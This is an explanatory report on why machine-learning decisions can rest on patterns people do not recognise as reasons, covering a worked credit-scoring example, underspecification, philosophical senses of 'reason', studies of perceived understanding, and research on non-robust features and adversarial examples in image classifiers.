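# Strange AI decisions: correct outputs reached by patterns people do not recognise as reasons

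## How a learned pattern becomes a decision

In machine learning, a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use it to score loan applicants, hospitals use it to read scans, and chatbots are built with it. These systems are often right, but they can be right because of a pattern that the people responsible for the output would not accept as a reason, or would not notice at all. A loan officer might learn exactly what decided an application and still not see why it should matter. Following a single pattern from a table of old records to a yes-or-no decision helps show how this can happen.

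### A lender and its felt pads

A fictional lender has records on 10,000 past borrowers. Each record shows what the borrower bought on the lender's store card and whether they later defaulted (stopped paying). Of these borrowers, 2,000 bought felt pads, the little discs that stop chair legs from scratching a floor, and 40 of those defaulted (2%). Of the other 8,000, 480 defaulted (6%). The lender wants a model, a program that predicts a new applicant's risk of default from their record.

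Each column of purchases in that table is a feature, a property of the input that the model can use. The default column is the label, the answer that the model should learn to give. Suppose there is only one feature, x, which is 1 for people who bought felt pads and 0 for everyone else. The model is then a formula with two adjustable numbers, or weights: a baseline b and a weight w on felt pads. A standard choice is to compute b + wx and convert it to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wx)).

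Training means finding good values for b and w. The program can start with w at zero and the same 5.2% risk for everybody, since 520 of the 10,000 defaulted. That predicts 104 defaults among the buyers of felt pads, where only 40 happened, and 416 among the others, where 480 happened. So the program lowers w slightly, raises b to compensate, measures the error again, and repeats this until no small change reduces the error. It ends with b at about −2.75 and w at about −1.14, which give a risk of 2% for buyers and 6% for everyone else.

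The program did not need any facts about furniture or people. Each step compared predicted defaults with recorded ones, and the result would have been the same if the column had recorded star signs but held the same ones and zeros. People who protect their floors may be careful in general, or they may own the floors and have money. Or the store may have run a promotion one spring in a rich suburb. The weight is −1.14 whichever explanation is true, but whether to expect the pattern next year depends on the explanation.

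A prediction isn't yet a decision. Someone at the lender has to pick a cutoff, say approval below 4%, and only then does a packet of felt pads turn a refusal into an approval. (With one feature, that cutoff would turn away four applicants in five. A real lender would use many more features, and the felt pads would matter mostly for people near the line.)

The lender is invented, but the pattern involving felt pads comes from a real case. In 2002 an executive at Canadian Tire, a large retailer with its own credit card, compared what cardholders bought with how they paid. The reporter Charles Duhigg later wrote, in a passage reproduced by the privacy blog TeachPrivacy, that people who bought felt pads or carbon-monoxide monitors "almost never missed payments", while buyers of cheap generic motor oil were much more likely to miss one. Premium wild bird seed was another good sign, Duhigg told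 Vigeland (2009) in *How credit card companies track you*. The company's explanation was that people who spend money on birds they don't own feel a moral obligation, and that the same sense of obligation makes them pay their debts. That may well be true, but the explanation came after the pattern was found, and Duhigg described no test of it in the interview. A model would have given bird seed the same weight without it.

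### Features that nobody chose

Somebody decided to record purchases of felt pads, but in many current systems nobody picked the features that most affect the output. These systems are neural networks, which are made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes a new number on. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that when a network makes mistakes in training, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights, and that this process produces the features at every layer. In a network for images, the first layers might come to respond to edges and later ones to faces.

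If the lender trained a network on thousands of columns of customers' purchase histories, a unit in a middle layer might respond to a combination of felt pads, brand-name motor oil and small grocery bills late in the month. A person looking at that unit might label it "careful household", but that would be a guess, and the combination might not match anything people have a word for.

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) illustrate this with a bigger, imaginary lender in *Making AI Intelligible*. A woman named Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a network named SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, too low for a loan. The network has 10 layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, and its input is around 100,000 numbers about her, including how many Twitter followers she has. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases to match the scores that human credit assessors had given.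 Its training label is therefore human judgement, whereas the felt-pad lender's is actual default, but a network can match the assessors' scores without reaching them the way the assessors did. Lucie points at one unit in the middle, whose first output is 13,483, and asks what that number means about her. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself. The bank can show her every multiplication but can't tell her whether the problem was her income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows.

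Lucie has run into two separate difficulties. The first is opacity, which means not knowing which features or steps produced an output. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) adopts Jenna Burrell's description of opaque systems, in which the person who receives an output rarely has "any concrete sense of how or why" it followed from the inputs. The second is a lack of intelligibility, which means people can't easily tell what a feature or a piece of reasoning stands for. Testing people is the best way to measure intelligibility, since designers are poor judges of what others will understand. The felt-pad formula has neither problem, because anyone can read its two weights and knows what a felt pad is. But it still lacks a link between the pads and the debt, and removing opacity doesn't supply one.

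Much of the recent work in AI concerns language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Many now write out a chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answers at once says "sugar cube". A model that uses a chain of thought considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues, and chooses the coffee bean. The second model's features are as hard to interpret as those of any other large network, but its chain of thought is written in ordinary words that people can read.

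### What accuracy on new cases can show

Before using its model, the lender will want to know that it works on people who weren't in the training data. The usual method is to keep some records out of training, called held-out data, and test the model on those. Suppose the lender held out another 2,500 past borrowers. If about 2% of the felt-pad buyers in this group defaulted too, and about 6% of the others, the model passes. A model that had memorised its examples, or relied on a column of pure noise, would fail.

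Passing a test on held-out records doesn't show which features the model relied on. Suppose that in the lender's files everyone who bought felt pads also bought a carbon-monoxide monitor, and nobody else did. The two columns are then identical, so any pair of weights that adds up to −1.14 gives the same prediction for every borrower in the files. One model could put all the weight on felt pads, a second could put it all on monitors, and a third could split it evenly. If the overlap also holds in the held-out records, all three get exactly the same score. But for an applicant who bought felt pads and no monitor, the first model estimates the risk at 2%, the second at 6% and the third at about 3.5%. With a 4% cutoff, only the second model refuses the applicant.

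D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general version of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. The risk of a model f is R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average, over cases X with true answers Y, of a penalty ℓ for wrong answers. Training searches for an f with low R, and the held-out test estimates R on fresh cases from the same source. If two models have the same R, neither step can distinguish them, even if they rely on different patterns.

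How much this matters depends on how often real procedures have ties like that, and on whether the tied models behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues tested both on production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language, and prediction from health records. They retrained the same system while varying only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that fixes the starting weights, and the resulting models did about equally well on held-out data. Then they ran stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to probe one aspect of behaviour, such as how a model does on a particular group of patients or on noisy images. In every application, they found models that had matched on held-out data but performed differently on the stress tests. If the new inputs were just harder, or the training data had pushed every model into the same mistake, one would expect all the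 models to get worse together.

Cappelen and Dever go further, pointing out that two networks trained on the same data might be tracking radically different properties that happen to agree on the cases tested so far. The experiments don't measure how common this is. They show that behaviour diverges, which is weaker than showing that the underlying features have little in common. But the weaker result is enough for the lender's purposes. A good score on held-out data justifies believing that something in the records predicts default among people like those in the records. It doesn't show what that something is, and some of the possibilities would stop predicting default as soon as conditions changed.

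### Three senses of "reason"

Suppose the applicant with felt pads gets the loan and somebody asks for the reason. The word can mean at least three things, which philosophers call explanatory, motivating and normative reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates them with the case of Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. The explanatory reason is that Othello believes she is unfaithful. The motivating reason, the consideration he acts on, is her supposed infidelity. A normative reason would be something that really favours killing her, and there is none, since she was faithful.

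A trained model's outputs have reasons of the explanatory kind, because they have causes. The applicant got the loan because the felt-pad column held a 1, the weight on it was −1.14 and the cutoff was 4%. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, traces the causes further back, using a fictional job applicant, Nora, whom an algorithm rejects. The outcome might have changed with different training data, a different learning process, a different learned function or a different way of turning Nora's CV into numbers. A large network's outputs have causes too, though nobody may be able to give a full account of them in a useful form.

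Whether a model has motivating reasons is disputed. On most accounts, an agent who acts for a reason must at least believe the thing in question, and on an influential view must also take it to count in favour of the action. The encyclopedia adapts an example from Warren Quinn: someone turns on a radio out of a brute disposition to do so, without seeing anything to be said for it, and seems not to be acting for a reason. The felt-pad formula looks a lot like that person. It puts out a lower risk when the column holds a 1, and there is no further state in which it takes felt pads to speak for anybody. (The view has critics, some of whom think that animals and small children act for reasons without any such thought.)

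Language models are a harder case, because a chain of thought can contain a sentence like "the steady income favours approval". Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this changes nothing. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and draws from them. When it generates several lines of reasoning and picks one, Keshet argues, the choice typically depends on likelihood, consistency or an outside scoring rule, and never on "the recognition and evaluation of reasons as reasons". Its words are about income only in the way a thermometer's reading is about temperature, because people supply the meaning.

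List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, starts from a different test, which goes back to Daniel Dennett. Whether a system counts as an agent with beliefs and goals depends on whether treating it as one explains its behaviour well. By that standard, talk of beliefs adds nothing to an explanation of the felt-pad formula, since two weights already predict everything it will do. It might add a good deal to an explanation of a chatbot that plans and carries out a long task. List sets out criteria and doesn't try to settle which current systems meet them. But on List's view, Keshet's description of the mechanism could not settle that question, because human brains also consist of parts that understand nothing. Keshet and List could agree about how a language model works. Keshet needs the further premise that such a process can't produce states with meaning for the system itself, and this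 premise is the hard part of the dispute.

A lender can use a credit score without answering this question. Cappelen and Dever hold that there are no reasons without content, but they present the opposing view through a character named Alfred, a sceptical engineer. Alfred thinks a credit score means nothing in itself, and that the bank should consider it only because it comes from reliable software. If Alfred is right, there is still a motivating reason, but it belongs to the loan officer, who approves the loan because the model estimates the risk at 2%.

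The remaining question is what really favours the loan, which depends on facts about the borrower and the debt, not on what happens in the model. Whether having bought felt pads counts in favour of lending to someone depends on the philosophical theory of normative reasons. Kearns and Star, whose proposal the encyclopedia describes, hold that a reason to do something is evidence that one ought to do it. A purchase of felt pads is evidence that the borrower will repay, so it counts as a reason for as long as the pattern lasts. Other philosophers hold that a reason is a fact that helps explain why an action would achieve something valuable. Buying felt pads doesn't explain why anyone repays a loan, though a careful temperament or comfortable income that goes along with it might. On this second account, the lender has a good reason to lend but doesn't know what it is. Pointing to the weight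 the model gives felt pads won't help, because, as Kasirzadeh argues, feature-based explanations can show which patterns a model used without explaining why anyone should trust the prediction.

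## What makes a decision strange to a reviewer

A loan officer can know that a machine based its decision on felt pads and still feel uneasy about approving the application. One paper attributes this unease to a machine making the decision at all, and another attributes it to the rule the machine uses.

### A decider without a mind

*The black box problem revisited* (Brożek, Furman and colleagues, 2023) argues that when people complain, as they often do, that a computer deciding legal cases is a "black box", they treat four separate problems as one. The first is opacity. The second is unpredictability, which means that the system's verdicts can surprise people. The third is justification, since a verdict may come without an argument to defend it. The fourth is strangeness, which means that the system doesn't decide in the way people think decisions are made.

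Brożek and colleagues begin their case for strangeness with an argument about opacity. They consider an algorithm that recommends sentences for repeat offenders, using a database too large for anyone to read in a lifetime. Its designers know how it looks for patterns, but not which pattern led to a particular sentence. The pattern might be, for example, that highly intelligent offenders without permanent jobs tend to break the law again. Nobody knows which pattern leads a human judge to a decision either, and psychologists are still trying to work out how minds find patterns. Brożek and colleagues cite research suggesting that people make most of their decisions unconsciously and that the result just appears in the mind. On this comparison, the mind is more opaque than the algorithm. Yet people don't reject court rulings on the ground that the judge's mind is opaque, so something other than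 opacity must explain why they treat algorithms differently.

The next premise concerns folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires, hopes and fears. When a judge hands down a long sentence, onlookers assume she believed the man was dangerous and wanted to protect the public. They do this so easily that they don't notice they are interpreting anything, so her decision seems transparent.

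Finally, people see what happens as either a physical event or an intentional action, and they count only intentional actions as real decisions. Brożek and colleagues argue that someone who knows a verdict came from a "soulless" algorithm can't treat it as an intentional action. The algorithm then seems to be doing something that only a person with a rational mind and free will can do. The researchers expect this impression to last because it comes from how people understand one another.

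Brożek and colleagues conclude more from their point about opacity than it supports. If people tolerate opaque judges, opacity can't be the whole reason they distrust algorithms, but it could still be a problem in both cases. Lucie, the mortgage applicant who couldn't find out whether she was refused because of her income or her late payments, would be just as stuck if a bank manager had refused her on a feeling. Courts also expect judges to give written reasons. Brożek and colleagues would answer that such reasons are mostly rationalisations, and that a machine could supply them too (they sketch a system with one part that decides and another that looks for a justification).

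### A rule without a story

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two properties of the rules that machine learning produces, and pay less attention to who decides. A rule is inscrutable if it has so many interacting parts that a person can't work out what it will do with a given input. A rule is nonintuitive if a person can state it clearly but can't give a sensible explanation of why it should predict the outcome. They chose "nonintuitive" over "counterintuitive" because people have no useful expectation for such a rule to contradict.

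Selbst and Barocas illustrate complexity with a real credit-scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had been there for between six months and 1 year 5 months got 30, and those between a year and a half and 3 years 5 months got 27. Applicants had to stay for at least seven and a half years to get back up to 39. This part of the system is easy to apply, but it's hard to see why someone who moved in last month should be a better risk than someone who moved in two years ago.

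Selbst and Barocas mainly argue that people use intuition, mostly without acknowledging it, to judge the rules that explanations describe. Many of those who demand an explanation want to judge whether a rule is acceptable, and a description of the rule doesn't settle that. So they ask whether the rule fits what they already know, and whether they can think of a story that would make sense of it. This works well for rules that are obviously good or obviously bad. But machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, and intuition is little help in judging those.

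Suppose a hospital's model for pneumonia patients relies on whether they have asthma. A doctor knows a lot about asthma and lungs, and can check whether the model has the relationship the right way round. If the model instead relies on whether patients have had skin cancer, the doctor can't explain why that would matter, but also has no good grounds for calling it a mistake.

Selbst and Barocas find that technical researchers tend to keep such a rule unless it looks clearly wrong. Several legal scholars lean towards throwing out a rule that nobody can make sense of, at least if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A Federal Reserve bulletin similarly recommended that each feature a lender uses should have a "nexus" with creditworthiness, a test that felt pads would probably fail.

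Both policies depend on people's ability to tell stories, which is not very reliable. One company's data suggested that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. Its chief analytics officer thought that installing a browser showed someone was an informed consumer who makes active choices. One could just as easily argue that people who replace a working browser are also more likely to leave a good job. Selbst and Barocas caught themselves doing something similar. They remembered an image model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, but until they looked it up they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and either version made a convincing story.

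Requiring causes in place of correlations wouldn't solve this problem, because causes can be just as hard to make sense of. A person's behaviour on a given day may depend on their sleep, mood and food in ways no one would find intuitive.

Brożek and colleagues locate strangeness in the decider, while Selbst and Barocas locate it in the pattern, so the two accounts can disagree about the same decision. Suppose a human loan officer approves people who bought felt pads, because her spreadsheet shows that they repay. Brożek and colleagues should find nothing strange about that, since she is a person with beliefs and aims, but for Selbst and Barocas the rule is as nonintuitive as it was in the machine. Now suppose a network refuses a loan because the repayments would be more than the applicant earns. Selbst and Barocas should find nothing strange about that, since the rule makes obvious sense,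 but Brożek and colleagues should, because a machine is still doing what folk psychology reserves for people.

### A working definition

In this report, a decision is strange if a reviewer who reads an accurate description of its basis does not recognise that basis as a reason for the decision. A reviewer is a person who has to accept, reject, check or answer for a system's output, such as a loan officer or a radiologist.

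This definition is closer to Selbst and Barocas, because it concerns the basis of the decision. If strangeness came only from the decider, every algorithmic decision would be equally strange, and refusing a loan over felt pads would be no odder than refusing it over income. The definition can also be tested by describing the basis of a decision to reviewers and asking whether they find it strange.

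Because the reviewer gets an accurate description, strangeness is separate from opacity. If the bank eventually discovered that Lucie's late payments had decided her case, the decision would have been opaque for a while but never strange. Strangeness is separate from unpredictability too, since a refusal that surprises everybody may turn out to rest on an unpaid debt that nobody knew about. And it is separate from error. A model that takes a harmless shadow for a tumour, because the shadow is shaped like one, has made a mistake that any radiologist would understand. (Some errors are strange as well, and those raise problems of their own.)

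Whether a decision is strange depends on the reviewer, because people differ in what they recognise as a reason. The same rule could be strange to a new loan officer and ordinary to a colleague who has studied card purchases for twenty years. A decision can also be strange under this definition whether or not the pattern behind it is actually a good reason for it.

Strangeness comes in three grades, depending on how much of the pattern the reviewer can follow. In the first, the reviewer can't perceive the feature. A model that reads scans might use a texture so faint that a radiologist can't see it even when someone points to the spot. In the second, the reviewer perceives the feature but sees no link to the outcome, as with felt pads and debt, or skin cancer and pneumonia. In the third, the reviewer sees the link but denies that it should count. Selbst and Barocas discuss an imaginary example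 of this from the legal scholars James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich. A model picks job applicants by their taste in music, which is correlated with both job performance and membership of a protected group. If musical taste predicts performance only because it indicates who belongs to the group, a manager can understand exactly how the rule works and still refuse to use it.

In ordinary English we would call that last case unfair rather than strange. It fits the definition because the manager still doesn't accept the basis as a reason for the decision, and because learning more can move a decision from one grade to another. Suppose the lender finds out that its felt pads sold mostly through a promotion in a rich suburb. The loan officer would then understand why buying the pads predicts repayment, but might still object to lending by neighbourhood.

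### Felt pads, sums and hunches

Under this definition, a false belief can make a decision stop being strange, as the felt-pad lender example shows. The loan officer needs an accurate description of the decision's basis, but not an explanation of why the pattern exists. An officer who assumes that people who protect their floors are careful with money will therefore recognise a reason, even if the real explanation is the promotion. The definition is useful only as long as nobody takes the fact that a rule seems natural to reviewers as evidence that it is sound.

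Brożek and colleagues imagine a deep network that only adds two whole numbers between 1 and 100. It is far more complicated than the job requires, but it has never been wrong in several million uses. They think hardly anyone would question it, because its answers are what people expect, and conclude that unexpected outputs cause much of the unease about AI. This is a problem because people want AI to find answers they wouldn't have expected.

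Only part of the adding network's basis is strange. Its features are the two numbers, and everybody recognises 17 and 25 as the reason for answering 42. Its steps are strange, because a person who read through all the multiplications would find nothing like carrying the one. Nobody minds this, perhaps because people expect the answers, but a simpler explanation may be that the answers are well tested and easy to check. There are only 10,000 possible pairs of numbers, so if the uses were spread evenly, each pair would have been tried hundreds of times in several million uses. Anyone can also check an answer by hand. A lender is in a much worse position, because each new applicant is a new case and a default can take years to show up. This suggests that a strange basis matters less when reviewers can check the output in some other way.

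An experienced nurse might have a hunch that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say why. Until someone finds out what the hunch rests on, it is opaque, and we can't use the definition to judge whether it is also strange. A doctor would accept a change in the patient's colour as a reason, but not a resemblance to somebody who died last week. Colleagues may well not worry that the hunch could be strange, and some experiments help explain why.

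### The illusion of understanding people

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and received a six-year sentence, partly because an algorithm had rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed because the algorithm was proprietary, so he couldn't learn how it had reached that rating. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) point out in *The Human Black-Box* that judges make the same kind of assessment every day without explaining how. The researchers suspected that people mistakenly believe they understand how judges do this.

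Each of the three experiments had about 400 participants, recruited online. Some read about a judge assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist looking for a disease in MRI scans. Others read about an algorithm doing the same job. Everyone rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half did so straight away, while the other half first had to explain the process in detail and write "GAP" wherever they couldn't. Each average below comes from about 100 people.

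| Who decides | Rating given straight away | Rating given after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm, same task | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm, same task | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm, same task | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain lowered the ratings for humans much more than for algorithms. The judge's lead over the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. The recruiter still led by 0.80 points, so the illusion may not account for the whole difference. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found the same illusion about human medical decisions in five experiments with 2,699 people (*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*).

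Bonezzi and colleagues think the cause is projection. People imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that judging the risk of reoffending is easy and that ordinary people are good at it, and told others the opposite. Participants rated their understanding of how the judge or algorithm assesses that risk, before and after trying to explain it. Ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points among people told the task was easy and by 0.48 among those told it was hard. For the algorithm, what people were told made no reliable difference. In another experiment, ratings for a radiologist fell by 1.06 points, but by only 0.36 among participants who had first written about how they differed from the radiologist.

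People also expect more explanation from algorithms than from humans. In the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi and colleagues describe three experiments in which participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far a decision-maker should have to explain itself. Ratings were higher for an algorithm than for a judge (5.79 against 5.17), a recruiter (5.66 against 4.73) or a radiologist (5.77 against 5.43).

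These results give limited support to one half of the argument in Brożek and colleagues, that human decisions seem more transparent than they are. The participants had no information about how the judge or the algorithm worked, whereas a loan officer often has some. People may also understand more than they can write down, in which case the lower ratings are too low. Finally, the ratings concern a process in general, not whether the basis of a particular decision counts as a reason.

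There is less support for the other half of the argument, that people can't extend this treatment to machines. When participants thought about how a radiologist differed from them, the radiologist lost the advantage over the algorithm. So people may be distinguishing between deciders who seem similar to themselves and those who don't, and a machine might fall into either group. It is also easy to make people feel that they understand an algorithm. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed they could look up an explanation, even if they never read it.

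### Whether strangeness wears off

Brożek and colleagues consider the objection that algorithms are strange only because they are new. Writing, steam engines, electricity and mobile phones all seemed mysterious once, and people got used to them. They grant that there may be something in this, but reply that a steam engine never seemed to be doing what only a person can do. To get used to a machine that decides, people would have to change their idea of what a decision is. This is possible, since concepts of agency differ between cultures, but Brożek and colleagues think the distinction between physical and intentional causes is at least partly inborn. People have seen intentions in rivers and trees, but they doubt that anyone who knows how an algorithm works could see intentions in it when it makes a vital legal or medical decision.

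This reply concerns strangeness in the decider and doesn't show that a strange pattern has to stay strange. The US sample form for credit refusals lists the number of recent inquiries on the applicant's credit report as one of its standard reasons. That reason might puzzle a newcomer, but a loan officer who sees it every week probably accepts it without much thought or a new theory of mind.

The claim about the decider can now be partly checked, because people talk to software every day. The systems Brożek and colleagues had in mind produced verdicts but didn't hold conversations. If people who know that a chatbot is software still treat it as having beliefs and intentions, Brożek and colleagues were too pessimistic.

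*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) in which most of a representative US sample attributed at least some conscious and folk-psychological experience to ChatGPT, and those who used it more attributed more. Familiarity may make AI seem less strange, but people who see a mind in ChatGPT may also be keener to use it. People seem willing to use mental terms for robots too. According to *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most of the human-like explanations that people expected from robots referred to perception, desire or thinking, and very few to feelings or choice.

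Surveys that ask more detailed questions find that people attribute less to language models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked US adults without specialist knowledge to rate the capacities of language models from 1 to 7. For reasoning, knowing, remembering and similar abilities, the average was 5.58 in November 2024 and 5.22 in August 2025. For a group of items that included free will and the beliefs and intentions that folk psychology relies on most, it was 2.14 and then 2.19. This is consistent with Colombatto and Fleming, because the average can stay low even if most people attribute a little experience to a chatbot. A five-minute video that presented language models as companions raised the ratings by only about half a point. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies from chatbots,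 most participants likewise described chatbots as programs or computations.

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, tested indirectly whether people see intent in an AI's replies. They showed 59 Mandarin speakers short exchanges, such as one in which somebody says they ate fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" The replies were the same for everyone, but about half the participants thought they came from a person and the rest thought they came from an AI companion. When a reply didn't fit, participants could put it down to irony, which is deliberate, or to a misunderstanding. They chose irony 842 times and misunderstanding 177 times for the supposed humans, compared with 634 and 455 times for the supposed AI. Participants were more likely to think the AI had made a mistake, but they still put its replies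 down to irony more often than to misunderstanding.

It isn't clear how seriously to take these attributions. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) raises the possibility that people make some of them without really believing them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that talking about a system's beliefs and goals can be just a practical way to predict what it will do, as it is for Dennett.

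Brożek and colleagues probably overstated how firmly people exclude machines from folk psychology, since people who know they are dealing with an AI partly apply it. But the low ratings for beliefs and intentions mean that much of the strangeness Brożek and colleagues described remains. These studies all concern mental capacities, explanations in general or conversation. None tested whether people who are told the actual basis of a chatbot's medical, legal or lending decision recognise it as a reason.

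## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

In the first grade of strangeness, the reviewer can't perceive the feature that decided the case. Showing that a model relies on such a feature is hard because nobody can find it by looking. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" and "truck", and it starts with a mistake they make. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes how researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for people to see, and a network then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

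Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. A picture altered to fool one network often fools another, and the second network often gives the same wrong label. Researchers had at first expected each network to have its own blind spots. To explain the shared errors, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alteration reverses patterns that people can't see but networks use, and that these patterns really help to tell one class from another.

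### Useful features and robust ones

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. In the simplest case, there are two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1, and f is scaled to mean zero and variance one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, which means that its value tends to have the same sign as the label.

A feature is γ-robustly useful if E[inf y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ. Here δ is a small change from a permitted set, and "inf" means that an attacker picks the worst such change for each input. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but isn't γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

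Suppose half the pictures show cats (+1) and half show dogs (−1). A feature for pointed ears is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If tiny changes to the pixels can make it wrong in only another 5% of pictures, its usefulness under attack is still 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. A faint pattern in the pixels matches the label in 80% of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. But if a tiny change can flip the pattern in any picture, an attacker can make it wrong every time, and its usefulness under attack is −1.

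Ordinary training rewards only the first number, so a classifier will use both features. The second number depends on which changes count as small, and researchers usually choose changes that people wouldn't notice. This choice connects non-robust features with the first grade of strangeness, because if a feature can flip without anybody noticing, people weren't using it to recognise the cat.

### A training set that looks mislabelled

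To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random as a target and changed the pixels very slightly to push the classifier towards it, so that the classifier might now label a photograph of a dog as "cat". They then labelled each altered photograph with its target class and put it in a new training set. To a person, the photographs in that set still look like ordinary dogs, ships and frogs, and most of the labels look wrong.

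Finally, they trained a fresh network on the new set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The visible content of the training pictures should have been almost no help, because a picture labelled "cat" was as likely to show a ship as a cat. The network scored 63.3%, whereas one that learned only from visible content would have scored about 10%, the same as guessing.

One might suspect that the alterations had added a trace of something visibly catlike to the dogs. So the researchers also tried a fixed rule, under which every dog might become a "cat", for example. Anyone who learned from the visible content of those pictures would call every dog a cat, and would get the ordinary test pictures wrong. The network still did far better than guessing. These were the results in 2019, including those for a cut-down version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs:

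| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result has held up. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) ran the random version on five kinds of medical image. A radiologist would have seen the new training sets as ordinary scans with the wrong diagnoses. Networks trained on them reached 59% on a tissue-classification task where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on a pneumonia task where guessing gives 50%. The images were only 32 pixels square, so it is uncertain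 how far this carries over to full-size scans.

These experiments show that invisible patterns are enough to classify many pictures, but not how often a normal classifier needs them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, give a rough idea. They compared a standard network with one trained to resist small alterations, using 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. On 10% of the photographs, only the standard network was right. When the researchers filtered out the fine detail, its accuracy on those photographs fell from 100% to 24%. On another 4.3%, only the resistant network was right, and there a milder filter raised the standard network's accuracy from zero to 32%. So fine detail can mislead a classifier as well as help it. (Photographs on which two networks disagree are probably borderline cases, which almost any change might tip, so these figures shouldn't be read as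 exact shares.)

If a classifier correctly identifies a dog partly from a pattern like this, an explanation that mentions only the ears and muzzle is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, people cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to them and faithful to the model.

### Ten thousand weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model in which a pattern is very reliable and yet easy to reverse. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

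If η is 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. The average of 10,000 such features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it has the wrong sign only if it is at least three standard deviations from its mean. The average therefore has the right sign about 99.9% of the time, much more often than the strong feature.

Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong answer, a tiny change compared with the normal spread of 1. The average then has mean −0.03y, so it is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift is far too small to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1.

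A more sophisticated classifier doesn't solve this problem. Standard accuracy is the share of right answers on ordinary inputs, and robust accuracy is the share when the attacker makes the worst permitted change. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in their model, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), provided the attacker can shift each feature by at least 2η. For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%.

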